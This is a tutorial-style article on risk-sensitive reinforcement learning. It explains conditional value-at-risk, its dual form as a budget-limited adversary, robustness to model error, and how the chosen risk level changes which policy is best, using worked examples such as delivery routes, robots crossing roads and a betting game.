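# Risk-sensitive and CVaR objectives in reinforcement learning: between expected and worst-case return

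## What do the expected, worst-case and tail-average objectives ask for?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The usual aim is to maximize the average total reward over many runs. An agent with a high average can still cause rare disasters, though, and in medicine or farming one disaster may outweigh many small gains. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning therefore replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. A popular choice, borrowed from finance, is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in safety-critical applications to prevent rare catastrophic events.

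The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Petrik's lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023) use pest control on a farm as an example. The state includes the pest population and the weather, the action is which pesticide to spray and how much, and the reward is the value of the crop minus the cost of the pesticide.

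A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random. One run of the policy is an episode, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards in it is a trajectory. The return Z is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory,

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same policy gives a different return in a dry year and a wet one, so Z is a random quantity. What a policy really fixes is a distribution of returns. An objective turns that distribution into a single number, and the number ranks the policies.

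### The average and the worst case

The standard objective is the expected return, E[Z]. Petrik shows three pest-control policies that score the same on this objective because each earns $1,000 a season on average. Profits cluster near that figure under one policy but vary far more widely under the other two.

The worst-case objective, at the other extreme, scores a policy by the lowest return that can occur. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) says it can reasonably be called "the most risk-averse risk measure", since it ignores the rest of the distribution. It also ignores how likely the lowest return is, so a crop failure that happens one year in ten counts the same as one that happens once in a million years. This is why Petrik calls the worst case simple but "overly conservative".

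"Worst case" can also refer to models instead of outcomes. In a robust MDP, the designer specifies a set of plausible transition models, computes the policy's expected return under each, and judges the policy by the lowest of these. The set might contain every model within some distance of a best estimate, and a larger distance leads to a more cautious policy. In the farm example, a farmer guarding against the worst outcome prepares for the most ruinous weather possible, while a farmer using a robust MDP prepares for the least favorable response to the pesticide that is consistent with the data, averaged over ordinary weather.

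This reflects a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that remains when the dynamics are fully known, such as next summer's rain. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the dynamics themselves, such as not knowing how pests respond to a chemical. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

### Three routes

A small example shows what the expected and worst-case objectives leave out. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. Short gives a return of 100 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Middle gives 70 with probability 0.95 and −30 with probability 0.05. Long always gives 40. The last two columns of the table use a risk level α of 0.2, so they concern the worst fifth of runs.

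| Route | Mean | Worst case | VaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle | 65 | −30 | 70 | 45 |
| Long | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The expected-return objective ranks Short first, although that route ends in a heavy loss one time in ten. The worst-case objective ranks Long first, which avoids the modest loss that Middle incurs one time in twenty but has an average return 25 points lower than Middle's. Many people would choose Middle. Neither of these objectives selects it, but CVaR at α = 0.2 does. A different α can rank another route first.

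### From a threshold to a tail average

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the return, the threshold that marks off the worst α fraction of episodes. Choosing by VaR at α = 0.2 in the table selects Short, the reckless route. Only a tenth of Short's runs return less than 100, so its VaR is 100, and it would still be 100 if the bad runs returned −10,000 instead of −100. Petrik makes the same point with two distributions that share a VaR of −8.2 at level 0.2 but differ in how bad the results below it are.

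CVaR averages what lies in that tail. To compute it for a finite list of outcomes, sort them from worst to best and collect probability from the bottom until the total reaches α, taking only part of the last outcome if necessary. For Short, the worst fifth consists of the 0.1 chance of −100 plus another 0.1 taken from the runs that pay 100, and the two halves average to 0. For Middle it is 0.05 at −30 and 0.15 at 70:

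(0.05 × (−30) + 0.15 × 70) / 0.2 = 45.

Equivalently, CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 up to α, so it never exceeds VaR at level α. A CVaR of 45 at α = 0.2 therefore means that at least 80% of runs return 45 or more.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains that a policy's CVaR is its expected return over the worst α fraction of trajectories. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the average of the lowest αn of n independent outcomes converges to CVaR as n grows. In 1,000 runs of Short, about 100 lose 100 each. The lowest 200 runs include all of those and about 100 successes, so their average is close to 0.

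Textbook-style definitions often use a shortcut, the conditional mean E[Z | Z ≤ VaR]. This equals CVaR for a continuous distribution, but it goes wrong when the quantile falls on an atom, a single value with positive probability. Short's VaR is 100, and every run of Short returns 100 or less, so the shortcut averages over all runs and gives 80. It gives 65 for Middle and 40 for Long. These are the ordinary means, so Short ranks first again.

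Leaving the atom out is no better. The average of returns strictly below VaR is −100 for Short and −30 for Middle, which are their worst cases, and it is undefined for Long, which has no returns below 40. Rockafellar and Royset (2015) distinguish CVaR from both variants in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*: "tail-VaR" includes the whole atom, "mean shortfall" omits it, and CVaR includes only the part needed to fill the tail. The distinction matters in practice because the return distribution consists entirely of atoms when a task rewards only success or failure, as does the empirical distribution from any finite sample of episodes.

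### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Sorting outcomes is awkward when the policy, and with it the whole distribution, is still changing. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around it for continuous distributions. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, then extended the result to distributions with atoms. In terms of returns, it reads

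CVaR(Z) = max over w of { w − (1/α) E[(w − Z)⁺] }

where (x)⁺ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The number w is a trial threshold. For each run, (w − Z)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of w, or zero if the return is at least w. Raising w by one unit adds 1 to the first term, but it also increases the shortfall of every run already below w, which subtracts the fraction of such runs divided by α. The objective therefore rises while the fraction of runs below w is less than α, and falls once that fraction exceeds α. The best w is the α-quantile, so the maximization also gives VaR.

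For Short at α = 0.2, the factor 1/α is 5:

| w | Expected shortfall below w | w − 5 × shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 0 | 10 | −50 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 120 | 40 | −80 |

The value climbs until w reaches 100 and then drops steeply. Its peak is 0, the CVaR that sorting gave.

The formula needs no special rule for the atom. At w = 100 the runs that pay exactly 100 have zero shortfall, so nobody has to decide how many of them belong to the tail. Acerbi and Tasche show the splitting explicitly. If w is an α-quantile, the expression in braces equals

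(1/α) { E[Z; Z ≤ w] + w (α − P(Z ≤ w)) }

where E[Z; Z ≤ w] is the mean of Z with all returns above w set to zero. When the atom makes P(Z ≤ w) larger than α, the last term subtracts the surplus at the price w. For Short this comes to 5 × (80 − 80) = 0. At α = 0.1 exactly, every w from −100 to 100 is a quantile of Short, and all of them give the same maximum, −100. The best threshold may be ambiguous, then, but CVaR itself never is.

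During training, one can therefore search for the policy and the threshold w together. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that optimizing over the decision and w jointly yields the same decision as optimizing CVaR directly. With w fixed, the objective is an ordinary expectation of a function of the return that penalizes shortfalls below w and gives no credit for anything above it. But that function applies to the total return for the whole episode, not to each step's reward.

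### Signs and levels

Throughout, a higher return is better and α lies between 0 and 1. CVaR equals the expected return at α = 1 and becomes more cautious as α decreases, tending to the worst-case return as α approaches 0.

Published papers follow several other conventions, and their similar formulas are easy to confuse. Work in finance usually counts losses, so the bad tail is the upper one, and labels that tail by the share of outcomes outside it, so Rockafellar and Uryasev's level of 0.95 is α = 0.05 here. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, minimize the CVaR of a cost but let α stand for the size of the tail, as here. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both conventions. It first defines CVaR as the mean of the costliest α share of outcomes, then gives a weighting that averages the costliest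 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the first covers a tenth of the outcomes and the second nine tenths. Expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and superquantile usually mean CVaR, though "expected shortfall" has had other meanings.

### Coherence

Finance also supplied a test for risk measures. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Restated for returns, they are:

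- If one return is at least as high as another whatever happens, its score is at least as high.
- Adding a sure amount to the return raises the score by that amount.
- Doubling every return doubles the score.
- The score of two risky returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

The last property means that pooling risks cannot create extra risk. CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks this one. Acerbi and Tasche give a counterexample with two bonds that never default together. If each has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise returns 0, and α = 0.05, then each bond alone has a VaR of 0 because it defaults less than 5% of the time. Together, the bonds lose 100 with probability 8%, so their VaR is −100. CVaR is −80 for each bond and −100 for the pair, which is above the sum of the separate values, −160.

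This defect matters in reinforcement learning even when there is no portfolio, partly because it makes VaR hard to optimize. Petrik considers two stocks in three equally likely scenarios: the first returns 1, 1 and 0, and the second returns 0, −2 and 2. As the share of money in the first stock increases from 0, VaR at level 0.4 rises to 0.67 at a share of two thirds, falls to 0.4 at a share of 0.8, and then rises to 1. An optimizer that moves uphill in small steps can get stuck on the lower peak. CVaR has a single peak in this problem, at a share of 0.8, where VaR has a local minimum.

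That advantage carries over only in part, because Rockafellar and Uryasev derive the single-peaked shape for decisions that enter the outcome in a suitably simple way, as portfolio shares do but neural network weights do not. Coherence has another consequence that holds in any setting. Rockafellar and Royset note that every coherent measure can be written as a worst-case expectation over some class of probability distributions. For CVaR, Chow and colleagues identify that class with the moves available to an adversary with a limited budget.

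## Why is optimizing CVaR the same as facing an adversary with a limited budget?

Suppose the delivery robot commits to one of its three routes, and an adversary then changes the probabilities of that route's outcomes. The adversary can make some outcomes more likely and others less likely, but it cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/α, add new outcomes, or change the return from an outcome. The lowest average return it can force is the route's CVaR at level α, so maximizing CVaR means choosing the route with the highest average return against this adversary.

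### Reweighting the outcomes

Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the weight by which the adversary multiplies an outcome's probability. Probabilities cannot be negative, so neither can the weights. The new probabilities must still sum to 1, which means that the weights average to 1 under the original probabilities. With the cap of 1/α added, the adversary's problem is

CVaR(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

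This is the dual form of CVaR. When the risk level α is 1, every weight must equal 1, so the adversary cannot change the probabilities. As α approaches 0, the cap on the weights disappears, and the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcomes.

The cap is 1/α because selecting a fraction α of episodes, by any rule, can make an outcome at most 1/α times as common as it was overall. If we select a fifth of all episodes, for example, failures are at most five times as common in the selection, even if it contains every failure. An adversary with a cap of 5 can thus do exactly as much harm as someone who picks the worst fifth of episodes. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) applies this reading to the losses of a trained model, where CVaR is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α.

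The adversary's best attack gives the maximum weight, 1/α, to every outcome below some threshold and weight 0 to every outcome above it. Under any other attack, some bad outcome has less than the maximum weight while a better outcome still has some. The adversary could then lower the average return by moving probability from the better outcome to the worse one, which keeps the total at 1. Multiplying by 1/α turns a probability of α into a probability of 1, so the threshold is VaR. If there is an atom at the threshold, it gets whatever weight brings the total to 1. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) gives the same closed form, stated for costs.

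Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, prove the equality by linking the dual form to the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Translated from losses to returns, their argument begins with any permitted ξ and any trial threshold w:

E[ξZ] = w + E[ξ(Z − w)] ≥ w − E[ξ(w − Z)⁺] ≥ w − (1/α) E[(w − Z)⁺].

The first step uses only the fact that ξ averages to 1. The second drops the returns above w, which could only have raised the average. The third replaces ξ by its cap. The right-hand side is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev maximize over w, and its maximum is CVaR, so no attack can push the average below CVaR. The attack described above lowers the average to exactly CVaR. If w is VaR, that attack puts no weight on returns above w and the full 1/α on every return below w, so the second and third steps hold with equality.

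For the three routes at α = 0.2, the cap is 5:

| Route | Chance of failure | Chance after the attack | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.25 | 65 | 45 |
| Long | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The last column matches the CVaRs found earlier by sorting. On Short, the adversary lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, a weight of about 0.56. It can't lower it further because the weight on failures is already at the cap and the probabilities must sum to 1. Long has only one outcome, so its weight must be 1.

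### From outcomes to trajectories

In an MDP, an outcome is a whole trajectory, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it. Chow and colleagues consider an adversary that acts on those transitions. At step t it multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor δₜ, and the new probabilities must again sum to 1. Its budget η limits the product of the factors:

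δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η for every trajectory.

Their Proposition 1 states that the lowest expected return this adversary can force is the CVaR of the return at level α = 1/η. The adversary multiplies the old probability of a trajectory by δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T, so this product is the trajectory's weight ξ. The weight meets the three conditions in the dual form: it is never negative, it never exceeds η, and it averages to 1 because the new trajectory probabilities sum to 1.

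The budget applies to the product of the factors by which the adversary changes the transition probabilities along a trajectory, so a larger increase at one step leaves less for the others. With η = 5, it can multiply one probability by 5, or two by about 2.2 each. If it spreads the budget evenly over 100 steps, it can raise each probability by only 1.6%. An adversary with a rectangular uncertainty set has no such trade-off because its budget resets at every step.

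The equality holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest CVaR is also the one with the highest expected return against its own worst adversary. *ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a training method in which a policy and an adversary with budget 1/α play against each other. Both players optimize only expected return, and the policy's risk aversion comes entirely from the adversary's budget. *ACReL* proves that if the two players come within ε of the game's equilibrium, the policy's CVaR is within ε of the best possible. The equality also means that averaging the returns of the worst α fraction of episodes gives the expected return under the best attack, so a designer who does this does not need to train an adversary.

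### The best factor at each step

One step of the argument needs more care. Any permitted set of step factors multiplies out to a permitted trajectory weight, but the equality also requires the reverse, that the best trajectory weight can be split into step factors. Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, show how to split it. Let hₜ be the history, meaning everything that has happened up to step t. The factor for the transition that extends hₜ₋₁ to hₜ is

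δₜ = E[ξ | hₜ] / E[ξ | hₜ₋₁].

The numerator is the average weight of all trajectories that begin with the longer history, and the denominator is the average for the shorter one. If the denominator is 0, the adversary has already given the shorter history probability 0, and the factor can be set to 1.

These factors meet both conditions. Averaging the numerator over the possible next states gives the denominator, so the factors average to 1 and the new probabilities sum to 1. When we multiply the factors along a trajectory, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the weight of the full trajectory, ξ, divided by the overall average weight, 1. The product is therefore ξ, which is at most 1/α.

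When no atom straddles the threshold, the best weight is 1/α for trajectories in the worst α fraction and 0 for the rest. E[ξ | hₜ] is then proportional to the chance, given the history, that the episode will end up in that fraction, and a transition that doubles this chance becomes twice as likely. The resulting distribution of episodes is the same as if we ran the original model many times and kept only the worst α fraction.

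A two-step example shows that the factor can depend on more than the current state. A robot crosses two roads. It is held up at the first with probability 0.25 and at the second with probability 0.2, independently. It earns 100 minus 50 for each delay, and it arrives at the second road in the same state whether or not the first one delayed it. The chance of at least one delay is 0.4. At α = 0.4, then, the worst fraction consists of exactly the episodes with a delay, and the budget is 2.5. The best attack looks like this:

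| At the first road | Probability before and after | Budget left | Chance of delay at the second road, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.25, 0.625 | 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| No delay | 0.75, 0.375 | 5 | 0.2, 1 |

If the first road has already delayed the robot, the adversary leaves the probability of a delay on the second road unchanged. If not, it makes a delay there certain. The mean return under this attack is 43.75, which is the CVaR. If the adversary had to use the same factors at the second road whether or not the first had delayed the robot, its best option would be to raise the probability of the first delay to 0.625 and leave the second unchanged. The mean would then fall only to 58.75.

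In Proposition 1, Chow and colleagues write each factor as a function of only the current and previous state. But the last line of their proof minimizes over all trajectory weights, and the example shows that factors restricted in this way cannot always produce the best one. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) extends the result and makes the dependence on history explicit.

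If the policy acts on the current state alone, the adversary needs to know only that state and the remaining budget, not the whole history. After each step, the game of Godbout and colleagues divides the remaining budget by the factor the adversary applied to the probability of the transition that occurred. In the table's "budget left" column, this gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 1 after a delay and 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 after no delay. The budget grows when a transition occurs that the adversary had made less likely. The adversary cannot build up budget on purpose, because making one next state less likely means making another more likely. Policies that react to the remaining budget are harder to evaluate, which causes problems for Chow and colleagues' value iteration.

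Chow and colleagues also assume a deterministic policy, so all the randomness comes from the environment. If the policy chooses actions at random, unlucky choices also affect CVaR, so the equivalent adversary must be able to reweight the probabilities of actions as well as transitions.

### What the guarantee covers

Because of this equivalence, optimizing CVaR can also protect against errors in the model. Suppose a policy has a CVaR of 45 at α = 0.2 in the training model, but the real environment has different transition probabilities. The likelihood ratio of a trajectory is its probability in the real environment divided by its probability in the training model. The policy's action probabilities cancel, leaving a product of transition ratios. If the likelihood ratio is at most 1/α = 5 for every trajectory, the real environment is one the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's expected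 return there is at least 45.

On the Middle route, the true failure rate can therefore be as high as 25%, instead of the assumed 5%, without the mean return falling below 45. At a failure rate of 30%, the ratio of the true rate to the assumed rate is 6, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the mean is 40. Maximizing CVaR selects the policy with the highest guaranteed mean over all models within the budget. The guarantee covers only the mean, and a single run of Middle can still return −30.

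The condition is harder to meet in long tasks because small errors compound. If a type of transition is 2% more likely in reality than in the model, a trajectory with 100 such transitions has a likelihood ratio of 1.02^100 ≈ 7.2. This exceeds the budget of 1/α = 5 at α = 0.2, and α would have to be below 0.14 to cover it. The policy may still do well in that environment, but CVaR at α = 0.2 does not guarantee it.

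The guarantee can also be too pessimistic. An ordinary modeling error, such as a wrong estimate of how often the second road causes a delay, is the same whatever happened at the first road. The adversary in CVaR can instead adapt its interference to what has happened so far. In the two-road example, the worst fixed error within the budget lowers the mean to 58.75, while CVaR is 43.75. Someone concerned only about fixed errors would be guarding against 15 points of loss that no such error can cause.

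### What the adversary cannot do

The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by some factor, so it cannot raise a probability of zero. Godbout and colleagues note that it can change the probabilities only of next states that were already reachable, which is why their method requires random transitions. An event that the training model treats as impossible stays impossible however small α is.

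In a deterministic simulator, the adversary cannot change the transitions. Each state-action pair leads to one next state with probability 1, so the adversary's factor for that transition must be 1. If the starting state and the policy are also fixed, the return is a single number, as on the Long route, and CVaR equals the expected return at every α. Lowering α then gives no protection, even if the simulator is badly wrong about the real world. If only the starting state is random, CVaR protects only against unlucky starts.

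One remedy is to model the uncertainty as randomness. A designer who is unsure of a floor's friction can draw a new value for each episode, which lets the adversary make slippery floors more common. Rigter and colleagues generalize this with a prior distribution over models, and the adversary splits its budget between making bad models more likely and making bad outcomes more likely within a model. The adversary still cannot choose a floor more slippery than any the designer included.

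CVaR policies sometimes perform well despite errors that the guarantee does not cover. Chow and colleagues tested this on a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going to a random neighboring cell. They trained one policy to minimize expected cost and another to minimize CVaR at α = 0.11, then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5. In 400 runs on altered maps, the expected-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4% higher.

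A crash in a cell that was free on the original map had probability zero during training, so no budget lets the adversary cause it. A more likely explanation for the result is that random moves made it dangerous to pass close to obstacles, so the CVaR policy learned to keep its distance, which also helped when the obstacles moved. This kind of benefit depends on the same precaution working against both the training noise and the model error.

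Finally, the budget limits ratios of probabilities, not forces, masses or friction coefficients, so the physical disturbance it allows depends on how noisy the simulator is. Suppose a simulator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm to a robot's position, and the real robot has the same noise but also drifts 1 cm to the left. At the real robot's most likely position, the real probability density is 1.65 times the simulated one. The ratio grows farther left and eventually exceeds 5, so even a budget of 5 does not fully cover this drift. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm instead, the ratio at the most likely position is about 5 × 10²¹. An adversary that pushed the robot directly could produce the 1 cm drift just as easily in either simulator.

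## How does the risk level change what a policy does?

For any fixed policy, CVaR rises from the worst-case return to the mean as α increases. CVaR averages VaR over all levels up to α, and VaR never falls as the level increases, so a larger α only adds values at least as high as those already in the average. As α falls, however, the best policy may stay the same over a wide range of levels and then switch abruptly to very different behavior.

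### Where the best route changes

The delivery robot's three routes show both effects. As long as α is at least 0.1, the worst α fraction of Short's runs contains every failure, and successes make up the rest. Its CVaR is therefore

(0.1 × (−100) + (α − 0.1) × 100) / α = 100 − 20/α.

The same calculation for Middle gives 70 − 5/α when α is at least 0.05, and Long returns 40 at every level. Short and Middle tie at 60 when α = 0.5, and Middle and Long tie at 40 when α = 1/6.

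| Risk level | Best route | Mean return | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Short | 80 | 10% |
| 1/6 to 0.5 | Middle | 65 | 5% |
| Below 1/6 | Long | 40 | 0 |

Lowering α from 0.51 to 0.49 reduces the robot's average return by 15 points and halves its failure rate, but lowering it further to 0.17 changes neither. The two routes have equal CVaR at the level where the robot switches between them, so the best achievable CVaR doesn't jump there. A designer who looks only at CVaR would therefore not notice that the robot's behavior had changed. It helps to compute policies at several levels and compare their means and failure rates.

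The same change in α can have a larger effect on CVaR when α is small. The formulas for Short and Middle are linear in 1/α, the adversary's budget. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) gives a general bound that also depends on 1/α. For costs between 0 and U, changing the level from α₁ to α₂ moves CVaR by at most U × |1/α₁ − 1/α₂|. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 changes 1/α by 0.14, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 changes it by 5.

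In some problems, the risk level does not change which policy is best. Wang and colleagues point out that this happens when the only randomness is an added amount that does not depend on the decision. For example, if every route had a fixed travel time plus the same random traffic delay, the route with the shortest fixed time would be best at every α.

### Saturation

Once α is no larger than the probability of a route's worst outcome, the tail contains only that outcome, so lowering α further doesn't change the route's CVaR. Short has a CVaR of −100 at every α up to 0.1, and Middle has a CVaR of −30 at every α up to 0.05. An adversary with a budget of 10 can already make failure on Short certain, so a larger budget has no further effect there. As α falls, the choice of route stops changing even earlier, because Long is best at every level below 1/6.

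Saturation can also hide differences in failure rate. Suppose two routes each return 100 on success and −100 on failure, and they fail with probability 0.2 and 0.3. At α = 0.1 both have a CVaR of −100, so the objective does not favor the safer route. At α = 0.5 their CVaRs are 20 and −20. A very small α can therefore remove the incentive to fail less often, in addition to increasing the number of samples needed for training.

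*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) includes a betting game that shows how cautious a saturated policy can be. The player starts with 5 units of money and may bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. A bet loses with probability 0.25, wins an amount equal to the stake with probability 0.7, and wins ten times the stake with probability 0.05, so the average gain is 95% of the stake. At α = 0.02 the best policy for CVaR never bets, as under the worst-case objective, and always ends with 5 units. The policy with the highest mean ends with 42 units on average, but with nothing in the worst 2% of games.

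### What caution costs

Chow and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the trade-off in a gridworld where a robot must reach a destination 48 cells from its start. Each move costs 1, a crash costs 40 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.95. They computed paths at three risk levels. As α fell, the average distance grew slightly and the chance of a collision dropped. Later work showed that their algorithm is not optimal in general.

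On the maps with shifted obstacles, the CVaR policy took a longer detour than the 4% rise in average cost suggests. With this discount factor, n moves cost 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), so the rise from 18.1 to 18.9 corresponds to about ten extra moves on a trip of roughly fifty. Chow and colleagues report failure counts only for α = 1 and α = 0.11, so it is unclear how much of the drop in failures a milder α would have achieved.

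The trade-off from using a low α varies from task to task. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models at several fixed levels, with each response as an episode and an automatic score as its return. When the task was to avoid harmful answers, the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 8.5 on the worst 20% of responses, while the one trained at α = 0.9 scored 5.6. The α = 0.1 model also scored slightly higher on the worst 80%, with 9.1 against 8.7, so there was no sign of a trade-off.

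When the task was to write positive film reviews, the cautious model scored higher on the worst 20% (0.66 against 0.29) but lower on the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89). The second gap is much smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that caution lowered the score.

### Caution that brings no benefit

Some of a CVaR policy's caution may not improve CVaR. Rigter and colleagues trace this to how Chow and colleagues' method tracks the adversary's budget. If a transition occurs that the adversary had given a factor of 0, the remaining budget becomes unlimited, and the policy plans for the worst case from then on. But trajectories that include such a transition have zero weight and are outside the tail, so raising their returns cannot raise CVaR.

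Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of a battery fault at the start, which makes its return 0 whatever it does. If there is no fault, it can take a safe job that always pays 40 or a bold one that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are those with the fault, so CVaR is 0 with either job. Worst-case planning picks the safe job, for an overall mean of 36, while the bold job would give a mean of about 82. A job that might lose 50 would lower CVaR, because its losses would enter the worst tenth.

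Rigter and colleagues address this by looking for the highest expected return among the policies with the best CVaR. Their algorithm follows the CVaR policy until a transition occurs that the adversary gave zero weight. After that, it permits an action only if the reward so far, plus the return the robot can still guarantee after taking it, is at least VaR. Among the permitted actions, it chooses those with the highest expected return. The switch never pushes an episode's return below VaR, so CVaR stays the same.

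They tested this on four tasks with 20,000 episodes per policy. Each table cell gives the mean over all episodes, then the mean over the worst 2%. Higher is better in the first two rows and lower in the last two.

| Task | Highest mean | CVaR, α = 0.02 | CVaR with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, profit | 164, −16 | 114, 14 | 150, 13 |
| Betting, final money | 42, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Submarine treasure hunt, cost | 315, 575 | 403, 502 | 352, 503 |
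| Driving across Los Angeles, minutes | 120, 316 | 167, 210 | 164, 211 |

In the inventory task, the tie-break recovered about 70% of the average profit that the plain CVaR policy gave up, with almost no change in the tail. The tie-break could not help in the betting game at α = 0.02, where the policy never bet. At α = 0.2 it raised the average final sum from 17 to 24, because the plain CVaR policy stopped betting after a jackpot even when further bets could no longer affect the tail.

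On the Los Angeles roads, the tie-break saved only three minutes. Nearly all the caution there was required by the risk level, which added about 44 minutes to an average trip and cut 105 minutes from the worst 2%. At α = 0.2, the average trip was only 13 minutes longer than under the policy with the best mean.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, reports no improvement from the method for some pairs of start and destination. The method also leaves some ties unresolved. At α = 0.5, Short and Middle tie at the first decision, before the adversary has ruled anything out, so the algorithm may still pick Middle despite its lower mean. The guarantee also requires solving the whole MDP exactly. Rigter suggests that a weighted combination of CVaR and expected return may be more sensible for larger problems.

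### Mixing the mean with CVaR

Such a mixture has the form

λ E[Z] + (1 − λ) CVaR(Z),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the mean. It also corresponds to an adversary, but a more restricted one. The adversary must leave every trajectory at least λ times its original probability, and it can multiply a probability by at most λ + (1 − λ)/α. Good outcomes therefore always count for something, which removes the indifference that led to needless caution in the battery example.

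At α = 0.05, CVaR alone selects Long. With λ = 0.75, the mixture scores 35 for Short, 41.25 for Middle and 40 for Long, so it selects Middle. It does so only while λ is between about 0.74 and 0.82, and above that it selects Short. The mixture's choice can therefore still change abruptly, and the designer has to set both α and λ. Unlike the tie-break, the mixture can also select a policy with a lower CVaR because its mean is higher.

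Another option is to maximize the mean subject to a minimum CVaR. Chow and colleagues note that the mixture also helps solve this problem, because standard methods turn the constraint into a weighted term in the objective. Rigter and colleagues object that it may be hard to find an achievable minimum that produces the intended degree of caution.

### How to choose α

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, start from a tolerable failure rate, using the fact that at most an α fraction of a policy's episodes return less than its CVaR at level α. A designer who can accept failure in 5% of episodes could therefore require CVaR at α = 0.05 to be at least the lowest acceptable return.

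Maximizing CVaR at α = 0.05 is not enough by itself, since even the best policy's CVaR might be below the threshold. The guarantee is also loose. Short's CVaR of 0 at α = 0.2 ensures that at most 20% of its runs return less than 0, but the actual figure is 10%.

Another approach is to choose α according to how far the designer trusts the model. If no trajectory is likely to be more than k times as common in reality as in the model, α = 1/k covers the error. Of the three routes, Short has the best guaranteed mean if the true failure rates may be up to twice the assumed ones. Middle is best if that limit is between two and six times, and Long is best if it is higher.

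These approaches can give very different values of α. A designer who tolerates failure in 1% of episodes and trusts the model to within a factor of 2 would get α = 0.01 from one and α = 0.5 from the other. The designer has to choose which problem α should address, or use α for model error and constrain failures separately.

The model error is often unknown in advance. Zeng and Dixit argue that any preset risk level is then likely to be too optimistic or too conservative, and their experiments with a four-legged robot support this. They trained policies in simulation on flat ground, maximizing mean return subject to a minimum CVaR, and ran 15 real trials of each policy on each terrain. On a ramp, the success rate was 55% at α = 0.05, 70% at α = 0.25, and 30% for a policy trained only on mean return. The most cautious policy took short steps and sometimes could not climb.

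On turf with hidden soccer cones, the order was different, with success rates of 85% at α = 0.05, 60% at α = 0.25, and 55% for the mean. All three policies succeeded every time on flat ground, but the most cautious one collected reward about 20% more slowly than the others. With 15 trials for each policy on each terrain, a gap of 15 points is only two or three runs, so the ranking of the two CVaR policies on the ramp is uncertain. Simulations with many more runs also found that the best level depended on the disturbance, which is one reason to set α after training.

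The right level also depends on what is at stake. Liu and colleagues doubt that one level suits every use of a language model. They recommend a small α for medical or legal advice and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes answers less helpful or less varied.

The stakes can also change while a policy is in use. Wang and colleagues give the examples of an investor who becomes more conservative in a downturn and a robot that enters uncertain terrain. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes a test in which α drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after 50,000 steps, and the agent should then move from one preferred state to another.

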